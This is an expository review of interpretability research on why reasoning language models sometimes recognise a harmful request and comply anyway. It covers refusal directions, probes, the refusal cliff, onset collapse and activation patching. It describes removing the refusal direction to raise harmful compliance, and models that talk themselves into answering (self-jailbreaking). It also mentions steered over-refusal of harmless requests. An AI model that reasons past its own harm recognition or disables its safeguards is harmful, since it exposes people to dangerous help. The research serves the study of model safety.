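# Tracing how reasoning overrides refusal in language models to attention heads and internal activations

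## Refusal, reasoning and the parts of a transformer

Large language models write text one piece at a time, and developers train the ones they release as chat assistants to refuse requests for harmful help. Many newer models, known as reasoning models, also write out a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace improves their results in mathematics and programming. As a side effect, some models write in the trace that a request is harmful, carry on reasoning, and then fulfil the request. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, want to identify the internal parts responsible, and to do that they first need a way to divide a model into parts.

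### The state at one position as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Each vector passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier token positions into the current one. It also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A component is a single attention head or MLP block.

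Components add to the vector and never replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They also showed that the output of an attention layer splits exactly into one term per head. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, the final state at position $i$ is therefore

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = e_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{l,h} + m_i^{l}\Big)$$

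where $e_i$ is the embedding, $a_i^{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_i^{l}$ the output of that layer's MLP block. (The formula leaves out details such as the rescaling of vectors between steps.) The model converts this final vector into a probability for every possible next token. If one reply opens with an apology and another with "Sure", the difference between them lies somewhere in this sum.

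The terms in the formula add up, but each component computes its term from what earlier components have written. A head in layer 10 has a direct effect, through the vector it adds, and an indirect effect, because it changes what later components compute. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components erase what earlier ones wrote. They developed their framework on toy models with at most two layers, leaving out MLP blocks, which they had found much harder to understand. Large models have the same additive structure, but their individual terms are mostly not as easy to interpret.

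Inside a head the computation runs in steps. The head turns the vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ up to the current one into a value vector $W_V x_j$. It averages these using attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one, and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

A different pair of matrices determines the weights, so a researcher can study which tokens a head reads separately from what it writes after reading them.

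### From prompt to final answer

Chat software wraps the user's message in fixed template tokens that mark where the message ends and the model's turn begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that an ordinary chat model must decide whether to refuse at the boundary between prompt and reply, because the first token it generates is already part of the reply.

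In a reasoning model, a reasoning trace follows the prompt, then a few end-of-thinking tokens close the trace, and the final answer comes last. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) calls the closing tokens the thinking-end template. They are the same whatever the trace contains, so they are a convenient place to compare internal states across requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the decision to refuse could occur at the step from prompt to trace, anywhere along the trace, or at the step from trace to answer.

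Once the model has generated a token of its reasoning trace, attention heads at later positions can attend to it just as they attend to the prompt. A small change in the model's internal state early on can alter which token it generates, and that token then influences everything after it.

### The refusal direction

The best-known internal account of refusal predates most of this. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after each instruction. For layer $l$ and position $i$ they subtracted one average from the other:

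$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This is the difference-in-means formula, with 128 instructions in each training set. It yields one candidate vector for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on other prompts while changing the model's other behaviour least, and called it the refusal direction. In 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the residual stream lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Since both interventions changed the models' behaviour, the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

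Later work has questioned whether a single direction mediates refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 results from Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they were geometrically distinct. Refusals on safety grounds grouped apart from refusals over missing capabilities or vague instructions. Steering along any of these directions still produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

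Yamaguchi and colleagues tried the method on four reasoning models. Removing the direction raised harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by a relative 5 to 30 per cent. The direction is still a useful measure of refusal in a reasoning model, but it seems unlikely to be the complete mechanism.

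### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

Arditi and colleagues' two groups of instructions also differ in both harmfulness and refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful ones. The difference between the groups' averages could therefore reflect either or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by looking at cases where a model mistakenly accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

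For each mistake, Zhao and colleagues measured whether the model's internal state was closer to the average for refused harmful instructions or to the average for accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful instructions that the model accepted were mostly closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last template token, they were closer to the accepted harmless ones. Harmfulness thus appears at the end of the instruction, and refusal at the end of the template. The researchers also computed a direction at each position, and on Llama 2 the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

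In a causal test, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so judging a request harmful called for "Certainly", while the tendency to refuse favoured "No". When they shifted the activations for harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction, the models began to switch to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No".

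A model can therefore comply while its internal state still marks the request as harmful. But Zhao and colleagues found that prompts that used arguments to get the model to comply sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too, so that the model represented the request as harmless. None of their models wrote a reasoning trace, but a model that writes one can produce that kind of argument there without any help from the user.

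### What counts as an override

An override occurs when a model detects that a request is harmful and would refuse it without reasoning, but complies after reasoning. If the model never detects the harm, it has failed to recognize a harmful request, which is a different problem. If it would have complied without reasoning, the reasoning didn't cause the compliance, even if the trace contains justifications for complying.

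Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, separated cases where a model failed to recognise a risk from those where it recognised the risk and still gave a harmful answer. They ran reasoning models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a safety benchmark. One language model judged whether the final answer was harmful, and another judged whether the reasoning trace had explicitly identified a risk. The trace had done so in nearly 80 per cent of the unsafe cases they analysed, and in 93.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In more than half of these cases, for every model they examined, the trace settled on answering with a warning attached. In most of the rest, it reinterpreted the user's intent as benign.

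Those shares support the first and third conditions, at least in the text. They provide no evidence about the second, because the count includes no run of the same model without its reasoning.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) comes closer. It tests models on 313 plainly harmful requests without trying to trick them. Models that gave harmful answers less than 5 per cent of the time did so 60 to 95 per cent of the time after further training on subjects such as mathematics or code. Between 20 and 60 per cent of those harmful answers followed a reasoning trace in which the model justified answering. In over 85 per cent of those traces, the model also correctly called the request harmful. But the extra training changed the models' weights, so the original models' low rate of harmful answers doesn't prove that the retrained models would refuse if they answered without reasoning first.

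Yong and Bach also followed one model, s1.1-7B, sentence by sentence through a trace and found that its internal measure of perceived harmfulness fell as the excuses accumulated. Such a model may barely register the harm by the time it answers, so it makes sense for the first condition to require only that the model registers harm at some point in the run. An explanation also has to establish whether that signal lasts until the answer.

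### Thinking on and thinking off

Testing the second condition requires a model that can run with or without a reasoning trace on the same weights. Qwen3, a family of open models released in 2025, can do this. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its developers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) adds that the smaller models acquired both modes by distillation from the flagship ones. To switch thinking off, the chat template inserts an empty thinking block, and the model goes straight to its answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) checked the prompts token by token and found the user's text in the same positions in both modes.

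*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared the two modes in four Qwen3 models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 300 harmful requests in ten categories. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The paper's "misalignment rate" is the share of answers rated harmful, which makes it a harmful-compliance rate.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Difference (points) |
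|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.94% | 15.39% | 7.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.72% | 9.76% | 5.96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.12% | 7.63% | 15.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.10% | 7.41% | 6.69 |

The rates also rose on two other benchmarks, HarmBench and AgentHarm. On HarmBench, Qwen3-32B's rate went from 4.52 per cent with thinking off to 30.21 per cent with it on. The AgentHarm results are weaker evidence because that set has 52 requests, and the gap for Qwen3-8B is only two requests.

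For Qwen3-32B, the difference between the two rates means that at least 15 requests in every 100 moved from an acceptable answer to a harmful one, and more if thinking also moved some the other way. For Qwen3-4B, up to two thirds of the harmful answers with thinking on may not be overrides, because the model may also fulfil those requests with thinking off. Qwen3-4B, at least, still seems to recognise harmful requests when thinking is on, since Yan and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless inputs by their internal states in both modes.

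The developers trained the non-thinking mode on separate examples, so the two modes differ in more than whether there is a trace. This affects the whole comparison, because some of the gap may come from that training rather than from anything in the trace. Yan and colleagues point to particular attention heads, and they report that fine-tuning on mathematics can also raise the rate.

Thinking does not always weaken refusal. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared the same two modes and found more risk with thinking on in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion), but higher refusal rates and safer answers in the mid-sized ones. All four models in the table fall between those extremes, so the two sets of results are in tension. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 and found that the rate of open non-compliance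 moved by at most 1.5 percentage points between modes. The style of refusal did change in Qwen3-32B. With reasoning on, bare refusals fell from 18.3 to 8.9 per cent and more refusals gave ethical grounds. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring, since counting refusals and rating the harm in an answer are different measurements. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also found that thinking brought no consistent improvement and that the trace's apparent deliberation had little influence on the outcome. Some developers train their models to reason about safety rules in the trace. One such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had a high overall refusal rate in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests. A good explanation should account for a shift that appears in some models on some requests, and should also cover the cases where the trace reinforces refusal.

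### What an explanation has to name

Suppose thinking turns a refusal by Qwen3-32B into a harmful answer. Perhaps an attention head at the end-of-thinking tokens attends to a sentence suggesting that the user is a student, and writes a vector that points against the refusal direction. Or perhaps no component writes against refusal, but one that normally writes towards it now does so more weakly. A head that normally attends to the harmful words in the prompt may now spread its attention over hundreds of tokens in the reasoning trace. Because its attention weights must sum to one, it attends less to the prompt and writes a weaker refusal signal. In both cases, the refusal signal drops at the same layer and the model gives the same answer.

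To tell such accounts apart, a component-level explanation has to identify the component responsible, the tokens it reads, what it writes into the residual stream, and the route by which this affects the answer. The route is often the hardest to establish. A vector written at the last token before the answer may affect the output directly, or only after a later head or MLP block has transformed it. A component that acts in the middle of the reasoning trace can also change which words the model writes, or change the internal state at that position, which later heads can read even if the words stay the same.

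## What probes and layer-by-layer measurements show

Most attempts to locate an override start by measuring how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal at each token and layer. Researchers do this either by training a probe or by projecting the state onto the refusal direction.

### Probes and projections

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the run, such as a coming refusal, from an internal activation. For an activation $h$, a logistic probe computes

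$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training on examples with known outcomes sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The sum $w^\top h+b$, called the logit, can take any value, and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. This conversion shrinks differences at the extremes. A fall in the logit from 8 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.98, while a fall from 2 to −2 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.12. A steady decline in the logit can therefore look like a plateau followed by a sudden drop in the probability.

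A projection needs no classifier. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the projection is

$$s=\hat r^\top h$$

which measures how far the state extends along that direction. Apart from its scale and its constant, a probe's logit is a projection too, onto $w$. The two measures differ in how researchers choose the vector. Probe training favours whatever best separates the two groups of examples. The difference in means takes in everything that differs between them on average, including their topics.

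The choice between a trained probe and a difference in means can greatly affect what the resulting direction captures. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to tell wrong answers from cases where the model declined for lack of knowledge. Nearly all of these refusals opened with an "As of" phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff, and the ten vocabulary tokens that scored highest on the probe's direction were all forms of "as". The difference in means instead picked up the topic of the question and how current it was. These were not safety refusals, but the result shows that a probe on a late layer may mostly detect the word the model is about to write.

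A probe's accuracy shows that a linear classifier can read some information from the activation, but not that the model uses that information. A projection onto a direction is better evidence of use if adding or removing that direction changes the model's behaviour, though only for the layers and positions where researchers have tested this.

### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues applied a logistic probe along the whole reasoning trace. Their positive examples were harmful requests from AdvBench that the model had refused. They counted an answer as a refusal if its first 32 tokens contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Their negative examples were harmless requests from a chat dataset with ordinary answers. They fed each request into the model with its reasoning trace and end-of-thinking tokens, and recorded the last layer's state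 at the final token. With 256 examples (the appendix instead gives 256 as the batch size), the probe reached over 95 per cent accuracy on held-out data and transferred well to another benchmark.

The researchers then measured the probe's output, or refusal score, at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose gradually, levelled off during the reasoning, and dropped sharply at the end-of-thinking tokens, a drop they named the refusal cliff. The plateau was about as high as in better-aligned models from the same family. On this reading, the model detects the harm and its activations favour refusal until just before it answers.

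In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the cliff was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the end-of-thinking tokens early, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3's thinking model had little or no cliff, and in such models the score could rise as the reasoning ended.

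Cutting the reasoning short is an especially useful test because it changed the refusal rate as well as the probe's output. This links the length of the trace to refusal in the same models that show the cliff. But a shorter trace also contains fewer arguments for complying and puts the closing tokens nearer the harmful request, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

The plateau is harder to interpret than the drop. Every positive training example was both harmful and refused, and every negative one was both harmless and answered, so a probe that recognised only harmful topics could score just as well. The researchers also trained the probe on the last closing token alone, where the model is about to produce the first word of its answer. A probe can reach high accuracy there by detecting that the model is about to apologise. In the middle of a trace the model is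 not about to apologise, and the same probe may respond mainly to the harmful subject. The plateau would then show that the model still registers harm, and the drop would show that it is not about to refuse, without requiring a separate "intention to refuse" in between. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, strongest at different positions.

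Another possibility is that a probe works less well at some positions. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) offers a way to check. It tested linear probes at six successive reasoning positions in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The probes missed 113 of 1,000 positive examples at the first position and 437 at the sixth, but they correctly classified about as many negative examples at both (906 and 917). If the probes had become generally unreliable, both kinds of error should have increased. Instead, the positive examples had come to resemble the negative ones. A comparable control for the cliff would be harmful requests that the same model goes on to refuse, whose scores should stay high at the closing tokens. The better-aligned models provide a similar comparison, but they have different weights.

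The growth with depth may also arise because the refusal probe partly reads upcoming words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used the logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate state into word predictions as though it were the final one. In 17 saved refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, "sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, and it ranked first in all 17 by layer 23. The paper warns that this does not show where a causal decision occurs. If the probe does partly read upcoming words, its output should change most in deep layers regardless of where the decision took place.

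The cliff also doesn't account for every rise in harmful compliance. Yan and colleagues found that four Qwen3 models complied with harmful requests more often with thinking on, but the Qwen3 thinking model that Yin's team tested had little or no cliff. Averaging may hide a cliff on some requests. Most of the harmful requests in Yan's tests still led to acceptable answers, so the average score could stay high even if the score collapsed on a minority of requests.

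### Onset refusal collapse

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a drop in the refusal signal at the start of the reasoning trace. They compared three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families, tracking the signal from the prompt into the first tokens each model generated.

Their measure is a projection, but not onto the usual difference in means. They first used edge attribution to pick 200 attention heads that support refusal in each instruction-tuned model. They then removed those heads, recorded how the state changed in each layer on harmful prompts, and took the opposite of the average change as that layer's refusal direction $v_l$. The measure at token position $t$ averages the projections over all $L$ layers:

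$$S_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t}\cdot v_l$$

The directions came from the instruction-tuned models, so Yang's team tested whether they also affected refusal in the reasoning models, and found that they did in both. On JailbreakBench, steering the 8-billion-parameter model (R1-8B) along the directions lowered its harmful-compliance rate from 45 to 21 per cent, and steering against them raised it to 75 per cent. For the 7-billion-parameter model (R1-7B), the rate was 59 per cent without steering, 27 per cent when steered along the directions and 87 per cent when steered against them.

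While the models read a harmful prompt, the reasoning models' signal stayed partly in line with that of their counterparts. At the first generated token it fell sharply, and the instruction-tuned models kept theirs. The researchers call this onset refusal collapse. To measure it, they took the gap between the two models, $G_t=S_t^{\text{IT}}-S_t^{\text{LRM}}$, where IT is the instruction-tuned model and LRM the reasoning model. They then calculated how much the gap widened from the last prompt token ($t=-1$) to the first generated token ($t=0$), relative to the average size of the four signals involved:

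$$R=\frac{G_0-G_{-1}}{\tfrac14\left(|S_{-1}^{\text{IT}}|+|S_{-1}^{\text{LRM}}|+|S_0^{\text{IT}}|+|S_0^{\text{LRM}}|\right)}$$

If both models start at 4, and the reasoning model falls to −4 while the instruction-tuned model stays at 4, the gap grows by 8 and $R$ is 200 per cent. But $R$ is also positive, at 80 per cent, if the reasoning model stays at 4 and the instruction-tuned model rises to 8, even though the reasoning model's signal hasn't collapsed. Readers therefore need the plotted trajectories to tell which model changed.

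Across 100 harmful prompts per pair, the mean change was 189 per cent for R1-8B, 20 per cent for R1-7B and 100 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. The size of the change did not track how often the models complied. R1-7B had by far the smallest change but complied more often than R1-8B on both JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. Two models are too few for a firm conclusion. The comparison for R1-7B is also imperfect, because the model was distilled from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 but compared with the general version.

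The researchers also intervened at the first generated token. On StrongREJECT, making the trace begin with the word "Safety" lowered the harmful-compliance rate from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent in R1-7B and from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent in R1-8B. Adding the refusal direction at that token lowered the rates to 15.0 and 7.4 per cent. Longer safety phrases were not consistently better than the single word. The researchers also trained an artificial token for the same purpose. Placed at the end of the prompt, it lowered the rates to 4.8 and 2.2 per cent. A token trained in the same way for the beginning of the prompt raised the rates above their original levels.

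The start of the trace is therefore a sensitive place to intervene, but this does not show that the natural drop in the refusal signal there causes compliance. All eight prefixes that the team tried mention safety, and later tokens can attend to the prefix throughout the trace. Such a prefix might help even in a model whose refusal signal had never dropped. A neutral word in the same position would have been a useful comparison.

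Two further results from Yang and colleagues weaken the link between the drop and harmful answers. R1-8B, the model with the largest collapse, also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts, whereas R1-7B stayed comparatively stable. Both distilled models also usually began their traces with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. Using the logit lens, the researchers found that these openers rose in the deep layers while refusal words fell, whether the run ended in a refusal or a harmful answer. Because this shift precedes both outcomes, it cannot by itself explain why some runs end in compliance and others don't.

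### Opposite ends of the same trace

Both teams studied the distilled 7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, so differences between models don't explain why one team places the failure at the start and the other at the end. A third measurement, from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, helps to compare their findings. It shows how well the model's internal state at each position separates runs that end in refusal from runs that end in compliance, in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

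| | Refusal cliff | Onset refusal collapse | Separation of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Probe trained on the reasoning model | Projection onto directions from the instruction-tuned model | Distance between average states, and a probe trained on outcomes |
| Layers | Last layer for the main curve | Average over all layers | Last layer |
| Main comparison | Earlier positions in the run, and safer reasoning models | Matched instruction-tuned model | Runs with the opposite outcome |
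| Result | Sharp drop at the end | Sharp drop at the start | High at the start, low in the middle, higher again at the end |

Position explains part of the disagreement. Yin's team rescaled every run, including the prompt, to a 0–100 scale. In a 1,000-token run, each step covers ten tokens, so a dip at a single token could easily disappear. But the disagreement extends beyond one token. When Yang's team placed their trained token at the start of the trace, the refusal signal stayed higher throughout the reasoning, so without that token the signal must have stayed lower well past the first word. Yin's measure shows a plateau within the same stretch, comparable to that of well-aligned models.

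The choice of reference model can also affect the onset measurement. The instruction-tuned model's first token may already be the "I" of an apology, while the reasoning model's is usually the "Okay" that opens its trace, and this difference alone could widen the gap between them. Yin's team avoided this problem by comparing models that all write a trace. A safety-trained reasoning model from the same family would be a fairer reference than an instruction-tuned one.

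The two results probably differ mainly because the measures differ. Yang's directions come from heads chosen for their effect on the first word of an instruction-tuned model's reply, right after the prompt. Yin's probe comes from the final closing token of a reasoning model, right before its answer. Each team built its measure at the point where the model it used would begin a refusal, and elsewhere the measure may respond to something else. If, in the middle of the trace, Yin's probe mostly detects harm and Yang's directions mostly track readiness to refuse, Yin's high plateau and Yang's low signal can both be accurate. This remains a hypothesis because neither team applied both measures to the same traces.

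Ri and colleagues' results bear on both accounts. They measured separation at position $t$ by dividing the squared distance between the average refusing state $\mu_R$ and the average complying state $\mu_C$ by the variance within the two groups:

$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert \mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)$ is that variance summed over all dimensions. In all four models, $J$ was high at the first token of the trace, fell during the reasoning, and rose again towards the end. A probe at the first token predicted the eventual outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusing run above a complying one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier that received only the first word of the trace performed close to chance.

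The first token's state can therefore distinguish runs that end in refusal from runs that end in compliance, even when that token is always "Okay". If the refusal signal fell by 5 in every run at that point, its average would drop sharply, but the gap between refusing and complying runs would stay the same. The low separation in the middle of the trace also fits the idea that Yin's plateau largely reflects harm, since a model may represent harm equally well in runs with different outcomes. But the separation could instead be low because states there follow many different words, which adds variance and lowers $J$.

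To test how early the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues cut traces off after 20 per cent of their length and sampled eight final answers from each. Most sets of eight agreed on whether to refuse, and their normalised variance was below 0.2 on a scale where an even split gives 1. If the distilled models behave the same way, a drop at the closing tokens would often produce an outcome that the trace had made likely much earlier. But Ri's team did not test the distilled models, which became more likely to refuse when Yin's team cut their reasoning short.

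The available evidence suggests that the onset drop is mainly a sign that the model has begun to reason instead of answering, though this could change if the drop is shown to be larger in runs that end in harmful compliance. The cliff is closer to the final answer and is absent from some safer reasoning models, so it is a better candidate for part of an override. But the drop there could just as well be the first visible sign that the model is about to comply.

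### Harm that stays readable in a harmful answer

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied the distance between registering harm and refusing in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which does not write a reasoning trace, and in versions of it that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One of these, FlexiDepth, can skip any of the layers from 17 to 32. It gave harmful responses to 41.67 per cent of harmful requests from WildJailbreak, compared with 8.33 per cent for the full model.

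The researchers trained a separate probe at each layer on the last token of the input. By layer 16, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 flagged 62 that still led to a harmful answer. FlexiDepth cannot skip anything before layer 17, so the first 16 layers ran in full on every token.

Li and Harris tested whether later layers affected the outcome by changing one skipping decision at a time while the model read the prompt. Skipping a layer that had run turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer. Running a layer that the model had skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one combination. Another 170 refusals did not change. A single later layer can therefore decide the outcome after harm has become readable, but it rarely did in this test.

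Larger changes had clearer effects. When the researchers restored every skipped layer during prompt processing, the harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak fell to 9.6 per cent. Restoring them only while the model wrote its answer left the rate at 36.4 per cent. A separate run started at a rate of 50 per cent and restored one layer at a time. Restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 during prompt processing lowered the rate to 21.9 per cent, while restoring layer 32 made no difference.

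These experiments intervene on the computation, so they are stronger evidence of cause than the position curves. But they also break the model in a way that reasoning does not, because every layer still runs with thinking on. Any failure to turn recognised harm into a refusal during reasoning must therefore come from what those layers compute. *SafeDepth* shows that a gap between recognition and refusal can open in the later half of a model, but it cannot separate the effects of the attention heads from those of the MLP block, because each intervention adds or removes a layer's attention and MLP computation together.

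### One curve, two causes

Even a perfect measure of refusal at every layer would leave the mechanism open. The residual stream is a sum, so a refusal score computed by projection is a sum too. If $o_k$ is what component $k$ writes at a given position, and the embedding contributes nothing to refusal, then

$$s=\sum_k \hat r^\top o_k$$

Suppose that, without reasoning, ten heads in layer 20 each add 0.5 to the refusal score and nothing else affects it. The score is then 0 through layer 19 and 5 from layer 20 onwards. With reasoning, the score is 0 at every layer, and the model complies. This could be active suppression, in which the ten heads work as before but an eleventh head in the same layer now adds −5, or loss of support, in which the ten heads no longer add to the score.

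| Condition | Ten supporting heads | Eleventh head | Score | Score after ablating the eleventh head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasoning, active suppression | +5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reasoning, loss of support | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Active suppression and loss of support produce the same curve across layers, but ablation, which removes a component's output, can distinguish them. Removing the eleventh head returns the score to 5 under active suppression but leaves it at 0 under loss of support. In the second case, a researcher would have to restore the ten heads' earlier output to bring back refusal.

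The curve would be more informative if the suppressing head were in layer 24. The score would climb to 5 at layer 20 and return to 0 at layer 24 under active suppression, whereas it would never climb under loss of support. The drop would narrow the search to one layer, but that layer might have 32 heads and an MLP block, any of which could have written the −5. Averaging over all layers, as in the onset study, would make even this drop harder to see.

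A drop from one token to the next is even more ambiguous. The state at an end-of-thinking token does not start as a copy of the previous token's state, so the refusal score there can be low because the heads bring in less of the refusal signal from earlier positions, even if no component subtracts anything. Yin and colleagues attribute the cliff to a small set of suppressing heads, but the cliff curve alone cannot rule out this other explanation.

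Ablating a head can also restore refusals even if that head didn't cause the override. For example, ten heads might each write 0.7 without reasoning while an eleventh always writes −2, which again gives a score of 5. With reasoning, the ten heads weaken to 0.2 each and the score falls to 0. Ablating the eleventh head raises it to 2, which might be enough to bring back some refusals, even though that head's output was the same in both modes. To attribute the override to that head, a researcher would also have to show that it writes more strongly against refusal when the model reasons.

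## How activation patching and ablation test a component

Activation patching replaces one internal activation in a run of a model with its value from another run, and measures how the output changes. Like ablation, it changes the computation, so it can show that a component affects the answer. Patching is especially useful for studying overrides because it compares what a component writes in two conditions, so it can distinguish a head that always works against refusal from one that does so only when the model reasons.

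### Two runs and one replacement

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. For refusal, it works as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, one that the model refuses and one that it answers, which differ in as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on the refused input and save its internal activations.
3. Run the model on the answered input and record the output.
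4. Repeat the run on the answered input, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single head at a single position, with the saved value. Everything later in the network then works from the altered state.
5. Compare the new output with those of the two ordinary runs.

Researchers usually repeat this test for every component of interest. They often measure the output using logits, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. A simple refusal score is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

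Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the patch causes by the gap between the two ordinary runs:

$$\text{restored share}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{comply}}}{s_{\text{refuse}}-s_{\text{comply}}}$$

Suppose the score is 3 in the refusing run, −2 in the complying run, and 0.5 after patching one head. Patching that head restores (0.5 + 2)/(3 + 2), or 50 per cent, of the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the share can also be below 0 or above 100 per cent. A patched score of 4 would give 120 per cent, and a score of −3 would give −20 per cent. The shares of separate components also don't have to add up to the effect of patching them together. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP blocks at once, the peak effect was typically at least 20 per cent larger than the sum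 of the single effects.

A high restored share does not always mean that refusal has returned. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model pushes its predictions towards uniformity, which raises the score of a run that strongly favoured one word. In the example above, damage that raised the score from −2 to 0 would count as restoring 40 per cent of the gap. Checking the two logits separately helps to detect this, because the logit for "Sure" would have fallen while the logit for "Sorry" had barely risen.

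Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to a probability because a probability cannot fall below zero. In one of their tests, the correct word had a probability of only 0.03 before the patch, so a head that worked against that word could barely lower it, and the search missed the head. A search could also miss a head that works against refusal if the model is already almost certain to comply.

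### What suffices and what is needed

Copying a state from a refusing run into a complying run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that state is enough to restore refusal. Copying a state from a complying run into a refusing run, which they call noising, tests whether refusal depends on the original state. The two tests can give different results for the same head.

Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry a refusal signal. A later component might produce a refusal only if it receives both signals, or it might need just one of them. Patching A alone then has these effects:

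| Patch | Both signals required | Either signal enough |
|---|---|---|
| A's refusing state into the complying run | Still complies | Refuses |
| A's complying state into the refusing run | Complies | Still refuses |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests would miss head A in one of the two arrangements. Real models can contain both arrangements, since some heads depend on earlier ones and others act as backups.

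Even when patching one component is enough to restore refusal, the refusal signal may have started elsewhere. For example, a head in layer 12 might detect the harm and a head in layer 25 might pass that signal on. The saved output of the layer-25 head already includes the contribution from layer 12, so patching it alone can restore refusal. This would show that the layer-25 head carries the signal, but the override might begin elsewhere.

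### Early experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat

In 2023, researchers used patching to look for the source of refusals in Llama-2-7b-chat, which does not write a reasoning trace. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", changing only the object, and padded the prompts so that the objects ended at the same position. They scored each run by the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

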